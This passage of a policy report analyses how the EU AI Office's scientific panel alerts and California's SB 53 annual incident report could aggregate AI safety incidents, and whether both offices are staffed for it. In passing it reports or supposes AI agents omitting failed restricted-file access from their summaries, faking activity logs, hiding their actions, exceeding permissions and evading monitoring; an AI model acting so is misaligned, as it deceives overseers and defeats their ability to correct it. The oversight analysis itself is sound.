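The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out two grounds for a panel alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. Suspicion is a low standard, so members could base an alert on public tests or their own research.

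The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the provider. The panel can add anything else it thinks relevant.

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. The call for members adds that the panel's secretariat may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and one or more contributors. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so drafting an alert on their own initiative is apparently unpaid.

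A majority of the whole panel must then support the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however few members take part. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This could affect whether an alert passes when members don't respond.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or order the provider to take measures. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert. The office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

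Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 only permits the Commission to use its powers. The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert, or to tell the Board that it received one.

### What the panel can read

The regulation gives the panel no standing access to the incident reports and model reports that developers have already sent to the AI Office. If the panel needs confidential information, a rapporteur can ask the Commission to request it from a provider. At least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise the rapporteur's request. The rapporteur has to show that the work is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office decides within two weeks and must give reasons if it refuses.

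Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the provider's answers, and only for a limited time. If that team has three people, at least 28 of the 31 members needed to pass an alert would be voting on evidence they hadn't seen. They would have to trust their colleagues' summary, which could leave out important details to protect a company's secrets.

These requests may be a better tool for aggregation than the alert itself, because they make it easier to compare developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request from the panel only has to be necessary and proportionate for one of the panel's tasks, which include developing ways to evaluate models, whereas the Commission's own requests have to serve its assessment of a provider's compliance. If the AI Office asked the panel how developers should test their monitoring of AI agents, a rapporteur could seek the same details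 from eight developers without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. Three experts would then compare all eight sets of answers.

### One model or several

Article 90 refers to "a" model and "the" provider. Neither the article nor the 2025 regulation settles whether one alert can cover several models.

There are decent arguments that a single alert can cover several models. The list of what an alert must contain is only a minimum, and legislators often write in the singular without meaning to exclude the plural. Article 68, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also describes the panel's task as warning about possible systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models", in the plural.

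But a joint alert could be less effective than separate ones. The AI Office has to close an alert only if it takes no measures. If an alert named three models and the office sent questions to one provider, it would have acted on the alert and could quietly drop the other two models. With three alerts, it would have to make three decisions. The safest approach is probably to issue one alert per model and have each refer to the others.

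Some shared weaknesses lie outside the models. The fault in Irregular's tests affected models from four developers, but Irregular isn't a provider, so it couldn't be the subject of an alert. The panel could have issued alerts about those models, although the risk came partly from how Irregular set up its tests. General advice would suit this kind of problem better than alerts. The panel can give the AI Office opinions and recommendations, and hold hearings with companies and other outsiders.

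| Route | Support needed in the panel | What the AI Office must do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | Act or close the alert within two weeks | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish it |
| Request for information from a provider | 20 of 60 members | Decide within two weeks and give reasons for a refusal | Nothing; only the rapporteur and contributors read the answers |
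| Opinion or recommendation | Depends on the panel's rules of procedure | Nothing specific | The text, unless it would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests |
| Hearing | Three members can propose one to the chair | Help to organise it, as part of the secretariat | Who took part and the conclusions |

A United Nations body has already published a general warning of this kind. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced a 40-expert group's assessment of the Hugging Face intrusion. The group started from one company's incident but drew a conclusion about the whole field: current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN group and sits on the EU's panel, said this was not an isolated observation. Any developer could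 read the findings, but no authority had to respond to them, nor would one have to respond to an opinion from the EU's panel.

### A weakness in three firms' models

Suppose a panel member who runs a university laboratory tests agents from developers A, B, C and D, running each agent 200 times. After each task, the agent has to summarise what it did. In 12 of its 200 runs, A's agent tries and fails to open a restricted file, then leaves the attempt out of its summary. B's agent does the same in 9 runs, C's in 15 and D's in none.

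The comparison across developers is more worrying than A's 12 cases alone, which A's staff might dismiss as a quirk. The agents from A, B and C hid a failed attempt in 36 of 600 runs, or 6%. If D's agent did so at the same rate, the chance of 200 clean runs would be 0.94^200, or about 4 in a million. D must be doing something differently, and the member suspects that A, B and C all bought training exercises from the same supplier.

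The panel could proceed as follows:

1. The secretariat appoints the member as rapporteur, with two contributors. Twenty members authorise a request for information, and the AI Office takes two weeks to approve it. The Commission gives the four developers three weeks to name their suppliers.
2. The three experts read the answers. A, B and C use the same supplier, and D doesn't.
3. They draft three alerts, one for each affected model. Each contains the test results for all four agents and refers to the other two alerts. The panel takes two weeks to discuss them and vote.
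4. The AI Office takes two weeks to decide on each alert.

The process takes nine weeks, and longer if the AI Office asks the panel for more information. The panel could save five weeks by skipping its own request for information, since the test results alone give it reason to suspect a risk. The panel would then describe a shared weakness in its alerts without identifying a shared cause, and the AI Office could look for the cause itself.

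Without the cross-references, the AI Office could split up the pattern again by giving each alert to a different official.

Even three perfect alerts wouldn't cover developer E, which buys from the same supplier but wasn't in the test. The supplier isn't a provider, so the panel couldn't have the Commission send it a request under Article 91. A short published opinion could fill this gap by advising all developers to check whether their agents' summaries leave out failed actions, and it wouldn't need to name anyone.

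### No known alert by December 2026

The European Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December 2026. Its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, doesn't mention one, and neither does its account of the meeting on 23 November. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the regulation's list of documents to publish doesn't include alerts. The panel could have issued one in October and the AI Office closed it two weeks later without the public hearing about it.

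Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on scientific panel alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, before its enforcement powers began. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

So far, the panel's known influence on enforcement has come through a less formal route than alerts. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, models that are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself, the panel contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert might have led to much the same requests, but only after 31 members had voted for it. The panel has little reason to issue an alert about a company the AI Office is already investigating.

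An alert is more useful when it concerns a developer the AI Office isn't investigating. Google and Meta apparently didn't receive the October questions, and alerts about their models would have forced the office to decide within two weeks whether to question them too.

At the November meeting, the panel was still scoping its first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and related social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Organising the work by type of risk rather than by company should make it easier to see weaknesses that companies share.

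### Independence and its limits

Panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare relevant jobs, advisory work and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Unlike outside testers, the panel can have the Commission demand information. It can also raise a problem that officials would rather postpone.

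The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members and chair. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat and decides whether the panel gets confidential information. The Commission lists Alessandro Abate as both a panel member and the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His dual role may help the two bodies work together, but he could vote on an alert that his own office then has to judge.

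Panel members also have limited time, since they generally have other jobs. Mantas Mazeika, for example, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that announced his appointment to the panel (CAIS, 2026). Gathering evidence about several developers for an unpaid alert is a lot to ask of someone in that position. The Commission can also appoint members to test models on its behalf, but it must take them off a panel task if the testing might affect their impartiality. An expert who had tested A's model could therefore lose a place on the team comparing A with B.

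Conflicts of interest are also harder to handle when an alert covers several companies. The secretariat has to manage conflicts, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a member with past ties to a company can vote on an alert about it. Suppose such members had to abstain, and eight of the panel's 60 members had ties to A, seven to B and six to C, with no overlap. An alert about A alone would need 31 votes from the 52 remaining members, or 60% of them. A joint alert about all three would need the same 31 votes from 39 members, or 79% of them.

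## California's annual summary of critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires Cal OES to disclose in a yearly report, at least in general terms, how many incidents developers have reported. The first report may contain very little. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to disclose the number of reported incidents to anyone.

### What Cal OES must produce

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to send an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. The report must give anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report. The section sets no minimum content, so a report containing a single number might comply.

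Cal OES must omit from its annual report any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. When it passes on individual incident reports, the office only has to "strongly consider" such risks. It could therefore send legislators a full incident report containing details it would have to omit from the annual report.

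According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that redacts one of its published safety documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The section on the annual report doesn't require the same of Cal OES, so readers may not know that something is missing from the report.

California keeps a register of the reports its agencies owe. The entry for the annual incident report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a first due date of 1 January 2027 and another every January up to 2038. In August 2026 the entry listed no title, filing date or link for the report. Cal OES doesn't appear to have announced a format or publication date since then, and its web page for the reporting portal doesn't mention the annual report. Section 22757.13 doesn't explicitly require publication, but the register has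 a column for links, so the report will probably be published online.

### What enters the report and what stays out

The report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, whenever they happened. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026, it has until 4 January to report it, and the section sets no deadline for Cal OES to review it. The incident would then miss the first annual report and appear in the second, due in January 2028.

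Cal OES can also count reports from the public that it chooses to review. It presumably can't count reports below the legal threshold, because they don't describe critical safety incidents. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to Cal OES, the office would probably have reviewed the report, decided that it didn't qualify, and left it out of the total.

The annual report does not include developers' internal-use summaries. Cal OES could still count the incidents that involved internal use, because developers must state in each incident report whether the incident involved it.

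Outsiders can't fill these gaps by requesting the original documents. The California Public Records Act lets people request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports. A newspaper therefore can't use the Public Records Act to obtain even a redacted incident report. The exemption doesn't mention the annual report, so people should be able to request that if Cal OES doesn't post it.

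Two other state bodies must report to the Legislature at the same time. One of them, the attorney general, must produce a separate yearly summary, also anonymised and aggregated, of disclosures from the employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. If Cal OES recorded no incidents and the attorney general recorded three disclosures, legislators would have good reason to ask whether companies were failing to report incidents. They couldn't be sure, because employees can also disclose other things, such as a company publishing a false statement about its safeguards. If each office reported one case, nobody outside the two offices could tell whether it was the same one.

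The Department of Technology's yearly advice covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition kept the summer's events out of California's system. The department's first recommendations are due by the same day as Cal OES's first report, so the department can't learn much from that report before writing them.

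### The July 2025 draft

An earlier version of SB 53 would have produced a fuller summary. Developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that required the attorney general to publish one yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. One office would have seen both sets of reports and could have matched them.

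The draft also counted more events as incidents, including any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. A model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring counted without proof of "materially increased catastrophic risk", although the draft already made an exception for tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Under that wording, the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face case would have been much easier to classify as an incident. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of internal use on their websites.

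By September 2025, legislators had limited the theft and loss-of-control categories to events that cause death or injury and made the internal-use assessments confidential. The committee lists both among the changes that addressed opponents' objections to the bill.

The final law is better than the amended draft in some respects. The draft would have excused developers with annual revenue below $100 million from reporting incidents, while the final law covers every frontier developer. The final law also added the question about internal use to the incident report. There is a decent argument for sending the reports to Cal OES instead of the attorney general, who in the draft would also have sued companies for breaking the law, because a developer may write more freely to an emergency office than to the state's lawyer. But Cal OES can pass incident reports to other state agencies, so the separation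 isn't complete.

### Anonymity with fewer than ten companies

Cal OES will have the same trouble with anonymity as the AI Office, because it can probably expect reports from fewer than ten companies.

Suppose the annual report lists one loss-of-control incident that injured someone, and the press has covered exactly one such accident, at developer A. Readers will know that the incident was A's. Identification alone barely harms A, since the accident is already public. The harm comes from the other details in the same row of the table. If the row shows that the model was in internal use and that the report arrived 40 days after the event, readers learn two facts that A gave the state in confidence.

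Competitors can work out more than the public can, because they know what they filed. If the report counts five cases of deception and developer B filed three, B knows that its rivals filed two. If developer C has described two such cases on its website, B also knows that nobody else filed any. A company that publishes details of its incidents therefore makes it easier to work out what less open companies reported.

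Statisticians have several ways to protect small groups, and each one removes information. The invented figures below assume that the Legislature has widened the definition to include incidents that hurt no one.

| Incidents reviewed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Deception | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
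| Total | 6 | 7 | 10 | 23 |

With the full table, a legislator can see that thefts have stopped while reports of models escaping control have quadrupled. The numbers are very small and better detection might explain the rise, but a hearing would still be worthwhile.

Cal OES could hide every count from one to four. This would remove seven of the nine yearly figures, including every figure for loss of control. It also wouldn't protect all seven, because in Year 3 a reader can subtract 0 and 6 from the total of 10 and recover the hidden 4. To prevent this, Cal OES would have to hide the total or the deception figure as well.

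Another option is to merge the first two rows into a category such as "security and control failures". The merged row would be 4, 4, 4, and a legislator would conclude that nothing had changed, even though one problem had replaced another.

Pooling three years gives figures of 5, 7 and 11, which are fairly safe to publish. But pooling also hides the increase in loss-of-control incidents and delays the first figures until after Year 3, when most of the models involved would be obsolete.

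A simpler precaution is to avoid putting several facts about one incident in the same row. Cal OES could publish the yearly count for each category and, separately, the median time from incident to report across all categories. Readers could still guess that A had the loss-of-control incident, but they couldn't tell how long A took to report it. The office could also describe common causes without linking them to a category or a count.

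Small counts would matter less if Cal OES received more reports. If eight developers reported forty near misses between them, few rows would have a single entry. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident therefore makes the anonymity problem worse and also leaves out most of what legislators would want to know.

### What a count of zero would mean

The first report may well record no incidents. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German wiki cases either. A developer may have reported an incident that the public doesn't know about, but nothing published so far suggests this.

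A count of zero for 2026 would be easy to interpret, because the incidents it leaves out are already public. The preamble to Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), an order on AI safety signed in September, describes AI agents trying to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". If the Office of Emergency Services then reports no incidents to him, the obvious explanation is that these attempts don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

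A count of zero in later years would be harder to interpret, because incidents can be missed at any step of self-reporting. Cal OES may also have received reports that it had not yet reviewed.

At the invented first-year rates used earlier for self-reporting, each event has a 10.8% chance of reaching Cal OES (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9). If ten events happen in a year, the chance that the office hears about none of them is 0.892^10, or about 32%. It would take 27 events to bring that chance below 5%. Even this assumes that each event's chance of being reported is independent of the others. In reality the same few lawyers classify all of a company's events, so one cautious or dismissive legal department can decide the whole year's figure.

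Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, reports that California officials wrongly declared that the state used no high-risk AI systems, then declared six a year later, including some they should have reported the first time. AI developers could have made a similar error before the summer's disclosures. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the incidents at firms other than OpenAI, so most of those firms could honestly have answered zero if Cal OES had asked for a count in June.

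Cal OES could make a count of zero incidents more informative by asking for nil returns. Once a year, each developer with nothing to report would confirm that it had searched its records for critical safety incidents, describe roughly how, and state that it had found none. Cal OES could then report, for example, that eight developers had searched and found nothing, which is a much stronger result than having received no reports. SB 53 doesn't require nil returns, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers would probably insist on a real search before anyone signed.

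### What a useful report could contain

Cal OES could publish several helpful figures without any change in the law:

- the number of reports it received from developers and from the public, and how many it judged to be critical safety incidents
- the main reasons why the others didn't qualify
- the number of incidents linked to internal use
- the typical time between an incident and its report
- how many large frontier developers sent their internal-use summaries on schedule

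The last figure goes beyond what the section requires, but a count of filings reveals nothing about their contents. It would also partly settle Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's doubts about whether anyone is complying with the law. Legislators rewriting the definition could use the second figure to see which part of it excludes the most events.

Other information would require new duties for developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reports on near misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which records developers must preserve. An annual report based on these investigations would include causes checked by someone other than the developer. The brief also recommends that developers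 plan how to fix each failure and that officials follow up, which would let Cal OES report how many of the previous year's problems remained.

Companies might resist this, so GovAI suggests a trial of "safe harbor" protections to encourage candid, early reports. But protections broad enough to reassure a company's lawyers could also excuse serious negligence.

A fuller report would also carry a political risk, because legislators could think a higher incident count meant the industry had become more dangerous when the counting had only improved. Cal OES would need to explain the difference on the same page as the count.

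Cal OES could keep reporters' identities strictly confidential and still be fairly open about what the state and the industry did after an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly treats the anonymity of reporters and the actions that follow a report as separate parts of a system's design.

Trends in internal use are the hardest item to report because the summaries vary in format and access to them is restricted. Cal OES could still say in general terms, without identifying anyone, that most developers had reported models working for longer without supervision than a year earlier, for example. Legislators could learn more from this about where risk is growing than from a count of injuries.

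### Changing the law after the first report

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a long guide to carrying out SB 53 by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi, and eleven others. They count triage, or sorting information about incidents to decide what needs attention first, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also argue that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word on the subject. One of the thirteen, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

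Triage affects what the annual report can contain. If staff keep only the reports that qualify as critical safety incidents, they will have only a small count to publish. Recording why the other reports fell short and what seems to have caused each event would let them write a useful summary even in a year with no critical safety incidents.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In a September order, Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency to study, in consultation with Cal OES, whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include a range of loss-of-control events, including those that large developers had recently reported. The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading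 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Early reactions to that part were favourable. *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive comments from the Governor of California's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI. He found the incident proposals close to what he would have recommended but warned that much depends on the bill's wording. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature, starting in January, to put "full incident reporting" into law. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, wants Governor Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

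A California bill passed in 2027 to change the definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, so the reports due in January 2027 and January 2028 would both use the current one. Unless legislators pass the change as an urgency measure, the first annual count to include escapes like those of summer 2026 would be due in January 2029.

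## Whether the two offices have the staff and tools for analysis

The AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, and California's governor requested two positions for Cal OES's work under SB 53. Two people may be enough to read what developers currently send to California, and a small part of the AI Office's team could read what developers send there. Checking and comparing the reports takes more people and rarer skills.

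### The work and the skills it needs

| Task | What staff do | Skills and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decide which reports need a phone call today | Experience with security incidents, and enough knowledge of AI agents to spot a serious failure in a dull description |
| Technical verification | Check a developer's account against logs, or rerun its tests | Machine-learning engineering, access to models and computing power |
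| Coding events to a taxonomy | Label each event by harm, cause and component | A written rulebook, and a second person to code a sample of the reports |
| Linkage | Find reports that share an event, cause or supplier | Database work, and permission to read every company's files |
| Trend analysis | Separate real changes from chance and better detection | Statistics for small numbers |
| Secure storage | Keep thieves out while letting analysts search | Security engineering |
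| Writing for publication | Explain findings without exposing companies' secrets | Clear writing and knowledge of confidentiality law |

Mistakes in coding reports spoil the later steps of the analysis, even though coding looks like clerical work. If two officials label the same 50 reports and agree on only 35, a small rise in "monitoring failures" may just mean that a different person labelled the reports that year.

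### The AI Office's team

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Commissioner Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*).

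It is unclear how much the team has grown since then. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would have roughly doubled the safety unit if they had all joined it. But in late September the New York Times found only about 40 people in the unit, as Uuk reports, and wrote that the office was still building the technical expertise it needs for enforcement. The 38 were probably either the existing team or recruits who hadn't arrived yet.

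Cybersecurity specialists are well suited to the incidents of summer 2026 because they can follow an account of how an agent obtained an access key. They can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, the office's lead scientific adviser since July, will support its work on testing models. The European Commission describes him as an expert in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which is close to what technical verification requires. The Commission has said much less about who will code the reports, link them and do the statistics.

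His appointment came about 19 months after applications for the post closed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, explains why the office hires slowly. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruits must be EU citizens, and some candidates take other jobs during the months-long hiring process. The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests that it missed this target or lost staff.

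Britain's AISI has found it easier to hire. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than ordinary civil service rates. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer attributes to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. AISI has no law to enforce, so its researchers can spend their time on models, while the AI Office's staff also have to deal with companies' lawyers.

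### The estimate of 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that it found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he doesn't explain how it arrived at 160. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for the same number, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech technology site AI Founders. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

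AI Founders compares the 160 with the 36 people now in place, which may exaggerate the gap. Pour Demain's figure covers all supervision of general-purpose models, and some of that work, such as checking copyright policies, may happen outside the safety unit. But AI Founders' point that such a small team will mostly respond to complaints is fair. According to the site, systematic enforcement would become realistic at around half the requested number.

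A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also expanded the office's duties to cover many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. Officials who might have compared incident reports may instead have to check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to an AI.

### The two posts in California

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, runs the SB 53 portal. It usually deals with cyber threats to public bodies. Cal OES offers these bodies free membership, through the centre, in a network for sharing information about cyberattacks. This work is decent preparation for triaging reports, storing them securely and linking related incidents, because criminals often use one method against many victims. It is less useful for deciding whether a model deceived its developer.

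The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53 in the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget. It describes the money as funding for setting up ways to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and doesn't mention analysing them or writing the annual report. Cal OES would have 1,914 posts in total, including these two.

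Legislators had little information for judging the request. The administration said the earlier estimate of SB 53's costs had left out Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill. The March 2026 agenda listed the request among items that officials would not present, and committee staff recommended leaving it open. Cal OES's acting director, Tina Curry, mentioned it only in passing at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. California's budget year starts in July, so none of this money was due until the portal had been running for six months.

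California planned to give its Department of Justice eight posts and $2.2 million for SB 53, four times as many posts as it planned for the office that receives the reports. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the attorney general, who heads the department, handles penalties.

Cal OES has some other expertise to draw on, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53. The governor also proposed two posts for a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity, and the people who fill them might be able to help with triage.

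SB 53 gives state staff no power to investigate a report or demand more detail. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law creates no dedicated regulator and no binding regulatory authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

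If a developer reports only that "an agent exceeded its permissions", an analyst can phone to ask which software was involved, but the developer can decline to answer. The analyst could pass the report to the attorney general, but the developer would probably be less cooperative the next time the analyst called.

Cal OES has also struggled to replace the state's emergency call system. It expected to finish in 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. Committee staff wrote that its earlier updates omitted or understated significant problems. A database of a few dozen AI reports is a far simpler project, and a well-protected spreadsheet might be enough for the first year. The complaint about the updates is more worrying than the delay, because Cal OES will also have to tell legislators what its annual AI report leaves out.

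### How many people the reading takes

The workload can be roughly estimated by assuming that 15 developers report to the AI Office and eight large frontier developers report to Cal OES. The other figures are also assumptions, except for California's default schedule of four summaries a year.

| Document | Per developer per year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Office (15 developers)** | | | |
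| Safety framework updates | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| Model reports and updates | 4 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Incident reports and follow-ups | 4 | 10 | 600 |
| Answers to formal requests | 1 | 40 | 600 |
| **Cal OES (8 developers)** | | | |
| Internal-use summaries | 4 | 12 | 384 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 15 | 120 |
| Published frameworks and transparency reports | 5 | 20 | 800 |

Reading every document would take the AI Office 5,100 hours a year and Cal OES 1,304. If an official has 1,500 hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the AI Office needs 3.4 people for this and Cal OES needs 0.9. If every document took twice as long, the AI Office would still need only seven of its 40 people. Cal OES would need 1.7 of its two posts, which would leave little time to run the portal or write the annual report.

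California's expected workload depends heavily on its narrow definition of an incident. If legislators added near misses and each developer reported 25 events a year, Cal OES would receive 200 reports. At 15 hours each, these would take 3,000 hours, enough to occupy two full-time staff, not counting the time needed to read summaries. Legislators who widen the definition should fund more staff in the same bill.

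The AI Office's figure looks adequate only if its other work is left out. Rerunning the main tests on one model from each developer would take four more people if engineers needed 400 hours per model. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would take another ten if each case occupied five officials for a year. That brings the total to about 17 people, not counting managers, the compliance dialogues or work on the next Code of Practice. Comparing reports would probably be the first job delayed when the team is busy, because the law sets no deadline for it.

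### Checking developers' claims

November's open letter to EU leaders asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results because, as Uuk summarises it, the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Officials can check compute use with fairly ordinary records. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, but its invoices show that it rented 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 6 × 10^25, nearly seven times what the developer declared. The developer might have used most of the chips for something else, but officials would know to ask about the difference. One engineer and one accountant could run this check for every developer.

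Evaluation results are harder to check because someone has to rerun the test on the same version of the model with the same tools. The AI Office can demand the necessary access, but it also needs engineers and computing power. Cal OES can't demand access, so two more engineers would help it little unless developers cooperated. The Carnegie Endowment's guide (cited here as Ziosi) says California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which includes testers outside government.

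### Outside evaluators and other governments

The Commission can hire outside experts to test models, but Christoph writes that there are fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models than there are staff in the small supervisory unit. Many of the qualified evaluators, such as Irregular, also earn their living from developers. Martino Lena also objects that extra experts would still grade models against standards the developers set themselves. Outside testing would make models easiest to compare if the AI Office chose one test and paid the same team to run it on every model.

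AISI could supply such a test, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has assessed Chinese models, could supply others. Sharing a test is much easier than sharing an incident file, because a test reveals nothing about a company. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, though the US government opposes international regulation of AI. The institutes also depend on developers for access to models. A European official relying on AISI would have had no results for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 on its release day.

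### Officials inside the companies

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. Anthropic has similarly committed to hosting outside evaluators. Embedded officials could see events before a company's lawyers decided whether to report them, which would address the stage where self-reporting loses the most information.

Placing four officials at each of five developers would take 20 people, half of the AI Office's safety unit. Most would have to live in the United States, and officials who work alongside the people they supervise may become reluctant to criticise them. Each team would also come to know one company very well, whereas aggregation needs knowledge across companies. Moving officials between companies every six months and having all the teams fill in the same short weekly form would help with the last two problems. A smaller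 trial could put one official in each company for a month after a serious incident.

### Using AI to read the reports

Language models can already extract dates, suppliers and causes from long documents and suggest which reports belong together. In the earlier example of 40 reports, ten of the 780 possible pairs were duplicates. If a model flagged 39 pairs, including nine of the ten duplicates, an official spending ten minutes on each could check them in six and a half hours, compared with 130 hours for all 780. The office would miss one duplicate, but an official who checked every pair would probably get tired and miss some too.

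Officials should check AI tools' output closely. An analyst who trusted the wrong dates in the OECD's AI-written summaries of the German wiki episode would not have linked it to anything else that spring. Officials also shouldn't send confidential reports to a developer's servers, or let one company's model sort the evidence about that company and its competitors. Running an open-weight model on the office's own computers would keep the reports off a developer's servers. To address the conflict of interest, officials could run two unrelated models and look at where their results differ.

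*AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by French government inspectors at IGAS, found that ministries were still separately developing general tools for tasks such as summarising and translation. It described specialised tools, such as those for detecting fraud, as the most promising, provided that agencies develop them with the staff who will use them. A tool for linking incident reports would also be specialised, and the AI Office and Cal OES could share its design without sharing any reports.

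The Commission may be slow to adopt such tools. In October, a group of outside advisers urged it to test AI in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The department that includes the AI Office would be an obvious candidate.

AI tools would help Cal OES less, because it has few reports and SB 53 lets developers keep them short. If a developer leaves out a supplier's name, software can't find it, and Cal OES can't make the developer provide it.

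## Aviation occurrence databases as a precedent

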